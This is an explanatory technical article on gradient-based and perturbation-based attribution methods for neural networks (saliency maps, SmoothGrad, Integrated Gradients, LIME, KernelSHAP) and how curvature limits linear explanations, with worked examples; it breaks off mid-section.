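# Local linear approximations as explanations of neural networks: their reliability and the benchmarks that test them

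## What is a local linear approximation, and how does it become an explanation?

A local linear approximation is a straight-line function that stands in for a more complicated function near one point. In machine learning, the complicated function is often a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of values, called weights, that are tuned during training to fit examples. Nobody can tell from the weights alone why a network labelled one photograph "boat" or rated one chemical as toxic. A straight-line function is much easier to read because each input has a single slope, and the steeper the slope, the more a given change in that input changes the output. Many explanation methods therefore replace the network, close to the input being explained, with its local linear approximation and report the slopes or some quantity computed from them. The result is called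 an attribution, a list of numbers, one per input feature, that measure how much each feature mattered to one output.

A network can be treated as a function f that takes a list of features, x = (x₁, x₂, …), and returns a score f(x). The features might be the brightness of pixels, counts of chemical fragments or numbers that encode words. A network that sorts inputs into classes has one score for each class, and an explanation usually concerns only one of them. The raw score is called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits of all the classes into probabilities. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) points out that the probability of one class can rise, even if its own logit does not, because the logits of the other classes fall.

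Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Without such a function, the network would be a single linear function with the same slopes everywhere, and an approximation would be unnecessary. A network with ReLUs is linear in pieces, so its slopes are constant within each piece and can change abruptly at the borders.

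### The first-order Taylor formula

The gradient of f at an input x is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature. The slope for x₁ is the rate at which the output changes when x₁ alone changes by a tiny amount. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the network, even for an image with many thousands of pixels.

Let d = (d₁, d₂, …) be a step away from x, and g = (g₁, g₂, …) the gradient at x. The first-order Taylor formula is

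f(x + d) = f(x) + g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + error

The local linear approximation is everything on the right except the error. For a smooth function, the error shrinks faster than the step does. The size of the error at a given step depends on curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the input moves.

The formula gives a prediction for a step d of any size, but it leaves out the error term that would show when the prediction is worthless. The slopes therefore need to come with a neighbourhood, the set of altered inputs over which the approximation is supposed to hold. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the input paired with a simple function that approximates the model there. It treats gradient explanations as implicitly supplying a linear function and a small ball around the input, with a radius that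 varies from method to method. If the region contains only the input, the simple function matches the model perfectly but reveals nothing beyond the prediction. If the region is the whole input space, the simple function has to replace the model altogether, and if it can, there was little reason to have the model.

### A worked example

The function f = x₁ × x₂ outputs 6 at the input (3, 2). Its slope is x₂ with respect to x₁ and x₁ with respect to x₂, so the gradient at this input is (2, 3).

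| Change from (3, 2) | Linear prediction | True output | Size of the miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 0.1 to both features | 6.5 | 6.51 | 0.01 |
| Set x₁ to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set x₂ to zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set both to zero | −6 | 0 | 6 |

Multiplying out the brackets shows where the misses come from:

(x₁ + d₁)(x₂ + d₂) = x₁x₂ + x₂d₁ + x₁d₂ + d₁d₂

The first three terms on the right are the linear approximation, and the last, d₁d₂, is its entire error. The error is zero whenever only one feature changes, however large the change, so the approximation is exact for a step of 3 in x₁ but fails when x₂ also goes to zero. The term d₁d₂ is an interaction, meaning that the effect of changing one feature depends on the value of the other. Checking a linear explanation by switching off features one at a time would therefore find no error on this function, because the check never changes both features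 together.

An attribution gives one number per feature, so it has no separate place for the joint effect of several features. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2015) builds image heatmaps from only the first-order terms, because most higher-order terms involve several pixels and are harder to divide among them. Other methods do divide interactions among features. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) proves that fourteen attribution methods can all be written as weighted sums of the effects of single features and of interactions between features. The methods differ in how much of each effect they assign to each feature.

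### From slopes to saliency maps

The term "saliency map" predates the deep networks that made it familiar. Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995), in *Visualization of Neural Networks Using Saliency Maps*, trained small networks on brain scans and wanted to see which brain regions the networks relied on. They defined the saliency of an input as the change in training error after removing that input. One of their datasets had 64 scans, each with 34,863 active voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels), so retraining a network for every voxel was impractical. Instead, they estimated the change from first-order and second-order expansions and compared the estimates with values computed directly, without retraining. The maps were almost identical, and even the first-order term alone was a useful approximation. The errors grew when they coarsened the scans to fewer voxels, as one would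 expect if the error depends on the size of the step, since removing one voxel is a smaller step when a scan has tens of thousands of them.

Mørch and colleagues scored each input feature over a whole training set. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues wanted a separate explanation for each prediction. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009), they proposed using the gradient of the class probability at the input being classified, which they called an explanation vector. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature would raise or lower the probability, and its absolute value shows how strongly.

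Their main test concerned mutagenicity, the tendency of a chemical to damage DNA. They described 6,512 compounds by counts of 142 molecular substructures and trained a Gaussian process classifier (a statistical model that outputs probabilities, not a neural network) on 2,000 of them. They then ranked the substructures by their average slope over the other 4,512 compounds. Nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19, and the five known to counteract mutagenicity ranked near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. Epoxides, a type of substructure, had slopes just below zero in almost all the steroids but positive slopes in almost all the other compounds that contained them. Chemists had established decades earlier that steroids are immune to the mutagenic effect of epoxides, an exception that a single global ranking would have hidden.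 However, the agreement with chemistry is evidence about the classifier and the explanation together, because if the classifier had learned false chemistry, a correct explanation of it would have contradicted known chemistry.

Baehrens and colleagues also noted that the gradient is zero, and so explains nothing, where the probability of a class is at its maximum, for instance in the middle of a tight cluster of examples. They suggested using the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, to find the direction in which the probability changes most. In their example, this identifies the relevant feature but gives no sign, because increasing or decreasing that feature lowers the probability. If the function is flat around the input, the Hessian does not help either.

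Simonyan and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks for images. They began with a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, so the size of each weight is a natural measure of that pixel's importance. A deep network has no such weights, so they used the slopes from the first-order Taylor expansion of the class score at the image instead. For each pixel they took the absolute value of the slope, or the largest absolute value across the channels of a colour image, and displayed the results as a saliency map. The brightest pixels in the map are those where a small change affects the score most.

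They expected the pixels with steep slopes to lie on the object, so they used the map to draw a box around it. In the localisation part of a 2013 image-recognition competition, this method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner's was 29.9%, but the winner, unlike their network, was trained on data that marked where the objects were. The result suggests that the steep slopes tended to fall on or near the object, but a localisation test cannot show whether the network's score depended on those pixels being there.

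### Sensitivity and contribution

A slope measures sensitivity, which is how much a small change in a feature would change the output. People who ask for an explanation often want to know the feature's contribution instead, which is how much its current value added to the output. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the example of a network that detects cars. Its slopes indicate what would make the image more or less of a car, while the more basic question is what makes it a car at all. The paper also points out that when sensitivity analysis scores each feature by its squared slope, as it commonly does, the scores add up to the squared length of the gradient, a measure of how quickly the output varies near the input, rather than to the output itself.

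*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) shows that a model's slopes can rank inputs differently from their contributions to the output. Suppose that capital in ten years equals 1.05 × x₁ + 10 × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an investor with another dollar should put it in the second. But if the investor holds $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second, the first supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second only $10,000. The model is exactly linear, so the approximation has no error. A better approximation cannot remove the disagreement, because the slopes measure the effect of adding a dollar, while the contributions measure how much of the total each investment supplied.

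A feature's contribution is measured against a baseline, usually a reference value that stands for the feature being absent. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares this to the way people blame a cause by implicitly considering what would happen without it. The paper suggests a black image as the baseline for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text.

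The simplest way to turn a slope into a contribution is to multiply it by the distance between the feature and its baseline. The product is how much the linear approximation predicts the output would fall if the feature were set to its baseline. For f = x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2), with a baseline of zero, the slopes are 2 and 3, which ranks x₂ above x₁, but both products are 6. They sum to 12, twice the actual output of 6. However, in a ReLU network with no bias terms (constants that a layer adds to its weighted sums), doubling the input doubles the output, and Montavon, Samek and Müller show that the products then sum exactly to the output.

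A different baseline can change the answer. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, take the same product function at (1, 1) and apply a method that averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half. With the baseline (1, 0), the second feature gets everything because it is the only one that differs from its baseline. They regard each answer as valid for its own comparison.

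Sundararajan and colleagues give an even smaller example, the one-feature, one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the plain gradient gives the feature no importance, even though the output would be 0 if x were at a baseline of zero. They consider this a fundamental weakness of gradients, and require any attribution method to give a feature a nonzero score if it alone differs from the baseline and the output differs too. This requirement is reasonable for a measure of contribution, but a measure of sensitivity should be zero at x = 2, because a small change in x there doesn't change the output.

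### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a linear explanation reliable may have any of three properties in mind.

Numerical accuracy is how close the linear prediction is to the true output over a stated step or neighbourhood. The step has to be stated because the error depends on how far the features move. For the product function at (3, 2), the error is 0.01 for a small step and 6 for a larger one. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg measure accuracy as a local loss, the fraction of data points in the region on which the simple function and the classifier disagree. For models that output a quantity instead of a class, they suggest a similar loss based on the mean squared difference.

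Explanation stability is how little the attribution changes when the input changes slightly and the prediction does not. Sarpong and Commey list a formal version, which requires the difference between two attributions to be at most a fixed multiple of the distance between the two inputs. They note that plain gradients do not satisfy it in practice. Even attributions that do satisfy it may be less stable than a user expects. For example, when the product function's input moves from (2.5, 2.4) to (2.4, 2.5), the output is 6 at both points and the gradient changes from (2.4, 2.5) to (2.5, 2.4). The gradient moves by the same distance as the input, but the top-ranked feature switches from the second to the first.

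Faithfulness is how well the attribution matches what the network does when someone changes features, usually by removing them (setting them to the baseline). Ancona and colleagues express the removal version as a property called Sensitivity-n, which requires the attributions of any n features to sum to the change in output when all n are set to a baseline of zero. They prove that none of the methods they studied can have this property for every n unless the model behaves linearly. For example, removing x₁, x₂, or both from the product function at (3, 2) lowers the output by 6, so each attribution would have to be 6 for n = 1, but the two would have to sum to 6 for n = 2.

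An explanation can have one of these properties and lack another. For the one-ReLU network at x = 2, the linear approximation is exact as long as x stays at 1 or above, and the gradient is constant over that range, so the explanation is accurate and stable there. But it wrongly predicts the effect of removing the feature. A method that returned the same numbers for every input would be perfectly stable but would provide no information about the network.

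None of the three guarantees that an explanation is useful to a person. In *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on image models, Fel (2024) found that attribution maps were enough for users to spot biases in simple settings but were ineffective in complex ones. One of the two hypotheses Fel then examines is that the maps show where in an image the model's decision comes from, but not what the model detected there.

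## Which neighbourhood does each explanation method approximate?

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) worked out the neighbourhoods of eight widely used attribution methods. They show that all eight fit a linear function to the model, although their inventors justified them on quite different grounds, such as game theory or the wish for less noisy pictures. The methods differ in which altered inputs they use for the fit and in how they measure its error.

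### The common recipe

An explanation in this framework needs four choices: a class of simple functions (here, linear ones), a distribution of random noise, a way of combining the noise with the input x (adding or multiplying), and a loss, which measures how badly the simple function g matches the model f at an altered input. The explanation is

the g that minimises the average of loss(f, g) over the altered inputs

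and the coefficients of g are the attribution.

The eight methods use two losses, squared error, which is the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching, which is the squared distance between their gradients. Han and colleagues accept a loss only if its average is zero exactly when f and g agree on every altered input. Gradient matching meets this condition up to a constant, since two functions with the same gradients everywhere can still differ by a fixed amount.

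A linear g has the same gradient everywhere, so gradient matching means finding the single gradient with the smallest average squared distance from the gradients of f at the altered inputs. This is the mean of those gradients. Every gradient-matching method therefore averages gradients of f, and the neighbourhood determines which gradients are included.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss | Attribution of feature i |
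|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | x plus Gaussian noise that shrinks to nothing | Gradient matching | Slope at x |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Gradient matching | Average slope over the noisy copies |
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Squared error | Coefficient of the best-fitting linear function |
| Gradient × Input | x times a number just below 1 | Gradient matching | xᵢ times the slope at x |
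| Integrated Gradients | x times a number between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching | xᵢ times the average slope between zero and x |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to zero | Squared error | Fall in output when feature i goes to zero |
| LIME | x with random features set to zero, those closest to x counting most | Squared error | Coefficient of the best-fitting linear function |
| KernelSHAP | x with random features set to zero, weighted by a formula from game theory | Squared error | Shapley value |

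The last five rows use zero as the baseline. Most of these methods also allow another baseline, which then takes the place of zero.

### Adding noise: plain gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME

The plain gradient has the smallest neighbourhood of all, and its slopes can depend heavily on the exact point. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, followed the slopes for a single pixel while they moved an image a very short distance. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the slopes fluctuated strongly. They proposed averaging the gradient over n noisy copies of the image:

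SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [gradient at (x + noise₁) + … + gradient at (x + noiseₙ)]

SmoothGrad adds Gaussian noise, whose standard deviation σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little change in the maps beyond 50 noisy copies of the image. They judged the maps by eye because they had no correct answer to compare them with. The usual σ was therefore chosen because it gave clear maps, and a user interested in changes of a particular size has a better reason to choose σ to match that size.

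C-LIME uses the same noisy copies but no gradients. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) defined it as a version of LIME for continuous features. C-LIME runs the model on the noisy copies, then fits a linear function to the outputs by ordinary least squares. It needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model whose internals are hidden.

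The two procedures look unrelated, but Agarwal and colleagues prove that they give the same explanation in expectation, that is, once the number of noisy copies is large. With one feature the argument takes two steps. The slope of a least-squares line through the points (a, f(a)) is the covariance of a and f(a), which measures how far they rise and fall together, divided by the variance of a. A result called Stein's lemma states that if a is Gaussian, then

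covariance of a and f(a) = variance of a × average slope of f

Dividing both sides by the variance turns the left side into the C-LIME slope and the right side into SmoothGrad. The proof for many features has the same form, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance. The proof relies on Gaussian noise, and the two methods generally differ for other noise distributions.

SmoothGrad and C-LIME can also differ when the number of copies is limited. Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of copies needed grows with the logarithm of the number of features for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than the number of features itself for C-LIME. In their tests on small networks trained on simulated data (2 features), company bankruptcies (15 features) and online shopping sessions (11 features), the explanations agreed from about 100 copies onwards, far fewer than the bounds require. However,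 a least-squares fit cannot determine more coefficients than it has data points, so 100 copies would not be enough for an image with thousands of pixels.

### Scaling the input: Gradient × Input and Integrated Gradients

Gradient × Input multiplies the slope by the distance from the baseline, as in the previous section, with the baseline set to zero. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) used it to improve saliency maps. The method uses only the gradient at x, so in the framework its neighbourhood contains only the inputs made by scaling x by a number very close to 1. It measures the function near x and extrapolates to the zero baseline.

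Smilkov and colleagues point out that the multiplication always gives a pixel with the value 0 an attribution of 0. If 0 encodes black, the map for a correctly classified black ball on a white background will never highlight the ball. The multiplication also makes the maps look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the image itself.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, replaces the extrapolation with an average over the whole distance. With a baseline x′,

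IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of slope i along the straight line from x′ to x

Sundararajan and colleagues prove that these attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness, and report that 20 to 300 gradient computations are enough in practice. They prefer the straight line to other paths from x′ to x, which also give completeness, because it is the only path that always gives equal attributions to two features that have equal values and are interchangeable in the function.

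The neighbourhood is therefore a line on which all the features grow in step, so it excludes an input with one feature at full strength and another at half strength. But the proof by Han and colleagues can be read as drawing a separate random multiplier for each feature, which would fill a box instead of a line. The two neighbourhoods give different results for the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of its two inputs. At (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, x₁ is the smaller all along the line, so Integrated Gradients gives 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. Averaging over the box gives 5/6 and 1/2, which sum to 4/3 although the output is 1.

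### Switching features off: Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP

The remaining three methods use masks, which are lists of ones and zeros. A one keeps a feature at its value and a zero sets it to the baseline.

Occlusion removes one feature at a time:

Occlusionᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x with feature i set to zero)

Ancona and colleagues show that Occlusion's score for feature i equals xᵢ times the average slope as that feature alone moves from zero to its value. Occlusion and Integrated Gradients therefore both average slopes over the full distance, but Occlusion holds the other features fixed. Occlusion needs at least one run of the model for every feature, and some versions take hours per image. People usually cover patches of an image instead of single pixels, and the patch size changes the resulting map. In an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map was concentrated on the main subject only when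 the patches were large.

LIME removes features in random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to explain any classifier in terms that people can read, so its features are not always the model's own. For text, each feature is the presence of a word. For images, it is the presence of a superpixel, a patch of similar neighbouring pixels, and LIME greys out the patches it removes. The method takes four steps:

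1. Draw random masks and build the altered input for each.
2. Run the model on the altered inputs.
3. Give each altered input z the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from x and σ is a chosen width.
4. Fit a linear function of the masks by weighted least squares, with at most K nonzero coefficients.

The limit K keeps the explanation short, because readers can't take in hundreds of coefficients. In one example in the LIME paper, a classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was 94% accurate on held-out data. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

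KernelSHAP is the same regression with different weights. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for weights that would make the coefficients equal to Shapley values, a way of dividing a payoff among players that comes from game theory. To compute a feature's Shapley value, add the features one at a time in some order, record how much the output changes when this feature joins, and average over all possible orders. Lundberg and Lee show that only Shapley values satisfy three properties together. The attributions must add up to the output (after adding a constant for the case where every feature is absent), a missing feature must get zero, and a feature's attribution must not fall when a change in the model raises or preserves its effect in every combination. For M features, the weight of a mask that keeps k of them is

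(M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or M, so the fitted function has to match the model exactly with every feature absent and with every feature present.

Under these weights, inputs with almost everything removed count as much as inputs with almost nothing removed, whereas LIME favours inputs close to x. With four features, a mask that keeps one feature and a mask that keeps three both get a weight of 1/4, and a mask that keeps two gets 1/8. When *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) replaced LIME's weights with the Shapley weights on two decision trees, the sizes of the attributions changed noticeably on one tree, and the direction of some estimated effects reversed on the other.

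KernelSHAP also requires a decision about what it means for a feature to be absent. Han and colleagues set absent features to zero, but Lundberg and Lee average the model's output over the values an absent feature might have taken. That average can take account of the features still present or ignore them, and Sarpong and Commey note that the two versions agree in general only if the features are statistically independent.

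### The same functions under all eight methods

The one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, with a baseline of 0, the eight methods produce three different results. The table also includes the product function f = x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2), because a function of one feature cannot show how a method handles interactions between features.

| Method | 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2 | x₁ × x₂ at (3, 2) |
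|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 2 and 3 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | 0.16 | 2 and 3 |
| C-LIME, σ = 1 | 0.16 | 2 and 3 |
| Gradient × Input | 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 3 and 3 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 6 and 6 |
| LIME | 1 | Between 3 and 6 each, depending on the weights |
| KernelSHAP | 1 | 3 and 3 |

The first three rows list slopes and the others list amounts of output, so 0.16 and 1 measure different quantities.

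The plain gradient's 0 is the right answer for someone who asks about sensitivity to a small change in x.

SmoothGrad gives 0.16 here because it averages the slope over noisy copies of the input. The slope is 1 below x = 1 and 0 above it, and a Gaussian centred on 2 with standard deviation 1 falls below 1 with a probability of about 0.16. This value is right for someone who wants the average sensitivity when x may be off by about 1 in either direction. It drops to 0.02 with σ = 0.5 and rises to 0.31 with σ = 2, so a SmoothGrad value is hard to interpret without its σ.

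Integrated Gradients, Occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all give 1, which is how much the output would fall if x went from 2 to 0. This correctly measures what the feature contributed compared with its absence. Gradient × Input is meant to estimate the same quantity but gives 0, because the slope at x = 2 doesn't reflect how the output falls once x drops below 1. That 0 is correct only for a small percentage change in x.

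The answer of 1 depends on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion would both give 0, because the function is flat between 1.5 and 2. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) describes this dependence as a possible drawback of baselines. Its method, FullGrad, uses no baseline and also attributes output to the network's constants. In this example, it assigns the whole output to the constant 1 at the front of the formula and nothing to x.

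This flattening, called saturation, also occurs in large networks. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) scaled down the pixel values of 30 random photographs and compared the resulting activations inside Inception, an image classifier, with those for the original photographs. In the deepest Inception layer, which has 50,176 neurons, the cosine distance (which is zero when two lists of numbers are proportional) was below 0.01 whenever the scaling factor was above 0.6. Darkening a photograph by less than 40% therefore hardly changed that layer's pattern of activity. This suggests that Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gets much of its total from very dark versions of the image, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

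The methods that agree on the first example differ on the product function. Occlusion gives each feature 6, because removing either one brings the output to zero. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP split the 6 equally, but they disagree on min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), where Integrated Gradients gives everything to x₁ and Shapley values give each feature one half. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result somewhat subjective.

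LIME's coefficients depend on how it weights the masks. The product function has four masks, and only the mask that keeps both features gives an output of 6. If all four count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 3 and 3 and a constant of −1.5. As the weights concentrate on the masks closest to x, the coefficients approach 6 and 6, the same values Occlusion gives. Changing σ therefore also changes how LIME treats the interaction.

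The equal-weight fit is also wrong at the input being explained, where it predicts 3 + 3 − 1.5 = 4.5 instead of the true output, 6. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) found that LIME systematically produced such mismatches on classification and regression tasks. They propose linear explanations that use a limited number of features and must reproduce f(x) exactly. The user sets a parameter that controls how tightly the altered inputs cluster around x. LIME sometimes had a lower average error over the altered inputs than these explanations, which Koriche and colleagues attribute to LIME not having to match f(x).

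### Does LIME approximate the right function?

Han and colleagues object that a function of masks cannot approximate a function of continuous inputs. LIME instead approximates a function that takes a mask, builds the altered input and runs the model on it. For the product function at (3, 2), this new function is 6 × m₁ × m₂, where m₁ and m₂ are the entries of the mask. It is the same at (1, 6), although the product's gradient is (2, 3) at the first point and (6, 1) at the second. The fit uses only the model's outputs with each feature either fully present or fully absent.

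The objection also applies to KernelSHAP and Occlusion, and Han and colleagues fit all three methods into the framework by treating the masks as the inputs. How much it matters depends on the user's question. If the user asks which words in a message led to its classification, it is natural to compare each word's presence with its absence. For a person's income or blood pressure, "absent" has no obvious meaning, and the user may well care about values in between. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, which is that no list of present and absent patches can explain a model that labels photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tone.

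### Model recovery as a test for choosing a method

Han and colleagues prove that no single explanation is accurate over every neighbourhood, so they propose choosing between methods with a test called model recovery. If the model is itself linear, a linear explanation can match it perfectly. A method passes the test if it returns the coefficients of such a model for some setting of the method's noise.

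With continuous features, the three methods that add noise pass because a linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so any average of them gives the coefficients. The other five methods return each coefficient multiplied by its feature's value. In the investment example, the plain gradient returns 1.05 and 10, while Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline returns $105,000 and $10,000.

Han and colleagues attribute the failure to fitting g as a function of the multipliers or masks instead of the altered input. Correcting this removes the final multiplication by xᵢ, so Gradient × Input becomes the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients becomes a plain average of slopes along the line. With the same correction, the mask methods recover a linear model, but they can still fail on other models. One example is a model that outputs sin(πx), explained at x = 1 by a sine function with an unknown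 frequency. The masks produce only the inputs 0 and 1, where the model outputs 0, so the fit would be the same for a model that always outputs 0.

Han and colleagues therefore recommend the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the corrected scaling methods for continuous data. For binary data, they recommend LIME, KernelSHAP and Occlusion, which recover a linear model on such data. They find none of the eight methods suitable for features with several discrete values, and suggest designing a new method with appropriate noise.

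They checked the theory on two datasets. The first, from the World Health Organization, has 2,938 records of countries' life expectancy and 20 other features. The second has 9,871 applications for home equity credit with 24 features, used to predict whether the applicant kept up with payments. On each dataset they trained a linear or logistic regression and three networks, with 3, 5 and 8 hidden layers of 8 units each.

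In the first experiment, they explained predictions for 100 test inputs with seven of the methods (all but C-LIME). They computed each explanation twice, once with a standard software library and once by minimising the loss that the framework assigns to the method, with 1,000 altered inputs for the methods that need sampling. The two versions of each explanation were very similar. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad formed one group, and the other five methods formed another.

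The second experiment tested model recovery on the linear regression for life expectancy, comparing the explanations of 100 predictions with the model's true coefficients. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the coefficients, and the other five methods recovered the coefficients multiplied by the inputs. The logistic regression for credit gave similar results. Since these outcomes follow from algebra in the linear case, the experiment mainly confirms that the software computes what the formulas describe.

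The first experiment is more informative because it includes networks, but those networks may have been close to linear. On life expectancy, their mean squared test error was about 0.000082, against 0.000098 for linear regression, and on credit they were 75% accurate, against 74% for logistic regression. Neither task seems to have required much curvature, and the size of the neighbourhood matters little when a model is close to linear.

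Model recovery is a reasonable test for an explanation meant to report slopes, but failing it is a poor reason to reject a method meant to report contributions. The investor who wants to know where the final capital came from needs the answer that fails this test. Han and colleagues' recommendation for continuous data therefore suits people who ask about sensitivity, but leaves open which method is best for questions about contribution.

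### Methods outside the framework

Several popular methods do not minimise any valid loss over a neighbourhood. Guided backpropagation, for example, changes the gradient calculation by discarding negative values at each ReLU in the backward pass, to emphasise whatever raised the output. Han and colleagues exclude it because earlier theoretical work found that its attributions do not depend on the model they are meant to explain.

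Grad-CAM makes a coarse heatmap from a late layer of an image network. The layer consists of many small maps, each showing where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each map by the average slope of the class score with respect to it, adds the maps together and keeps the positive part. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) points out that saturation affects Grad-CAM too, since it also relies on gradients at one point. Grad-CAM scores regions of an internal layer and gives no slopes for the input features, which is a simpler reason to exclude it from the framework than the one Han and colleagues give. They exclude it on the same ground as guided backpropagation, citing work on methods that use the gradient of a logit, but that ground would also exclude the plain gradient of a logit, which is inside the framework.

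DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced, runs the network on both the input and a baseline. In the backward pass, it replaces the slope of each nonlinear function with the function's average slope between the baseline and the input. It therefore gives 1 on the saturation example, as Integrated Gradients does, but needs only one backward pass. Ancona and colleagues found that it approximates Integrated Gradients well in most cases, but not in recurrent networks that multiply signals together.

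Han and colleagues exclude DeepLIFT because it lacks what Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance: two networks that always give the same output should get the same attributions. For example, these two networks agree on every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Two networks that compute the same function both output 1 at the input (3, 1). With a baseline of zero, DeepLIFT attributes 1.5 and −0.5 to the two inputs in the first network but 2 and −1 in the second, while Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 in both. An approximation of a function cannot depend on how the function is implemented, so DeepLIFT does not approximate the function.

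Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the units of each layer in turn, in proportion to what each unit passed forward. Han and colleagues exclude it for the same reason. However, Ancona and colleagues prove that a common version of LRP is identical to Gradient × Input in networks whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, and in those networks it does approximate the function. Sarpong and Commey classify LRP and DeepLIFT by the quantity they pass backward through the network, which does not involve a neighbourhood.

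Even the saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues fall outside, because they show absolute values. Without signs, an explanation cannot recover a negative coefficient.

None of this shows that the excluded methods give worse explanations. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain both the patterns GATA and CAGATG, rather than just one. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, but Gradient × Input missed GATA. The test used a single network and artificial sequences, but the researchers had planted the patterns themselves, so they knew that the correct label depended on both.

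## How does curvature limit a linear explanation?

The higher a network's curvature near an input, the shorter the distance over which a linear explanation stays accurate.

### The second-order error term

For a short step on a smooth function, most of the error in the first-order Taylor formula usually comes from the second derivatives. The Hessian H has one row and one column per feature, and its entry Hᵢⱼ is the rate at which the slope for feature i changes as feature j moves. Adding it to the formula gives

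f(x + d) = f(x) + gᵀd + ½dᵀHd + smaller terms

Here gᵀd means g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + …, and dᵀHd is the sum of Hᵢⱼdᵢdⱼ over all features i and j, including i = j. The factor of ½ appears because the slope changes steadily along the step, so the error from using the starting slope grows from zero to its final value and averages half of that value. For f = x₁ × x₂, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, so ½dᵀHd = ½(d₁d₂ + d₂d₁) = d₁d₂, the interaction that was the whole error in the first section.

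A bound on the error needs only one number, L, the most the gradient can change per unit of distance. After a distance s along the step, the slope in the step's direction is off by at most Ls. The total error over a step of length r is therefore at most the area of a triangle with base r and height Lr:

error ≤ Lr²/2

With L = 4 and a step of r = 0.1, the error is at most 4 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.02. Doubling the step to 0.2 raises this bound to 0.08, and a step of 1 raises it to 2.

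The product function has L = 1. Adding 0.1 to both features at (3, 2) gives r² = 0.02 and a bound of 0.01, which equals the error in the earlier table. Setting both features to zero gives a bound of 6.5 and an actual error of 6. Setting only x₁ to zero gives a bound of 4.5 but no error, because the bound uses the greatest curvature in any direction and the function is linear when only x₁ changes.

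Small changes to many features add up to a long step for the linear approximation, even if they are too faint to see. For example, changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01 gives a step of length r = 1, the same as changing one pixel by 1.

### Normalised curvature

An error of 0.02 hardly matters if the output changes by 5, but it matters a great deal if the output changes by 0.01. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore measure curvature relative to the slopes:

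normalised curvature = size of the Hessian / size of the gradient

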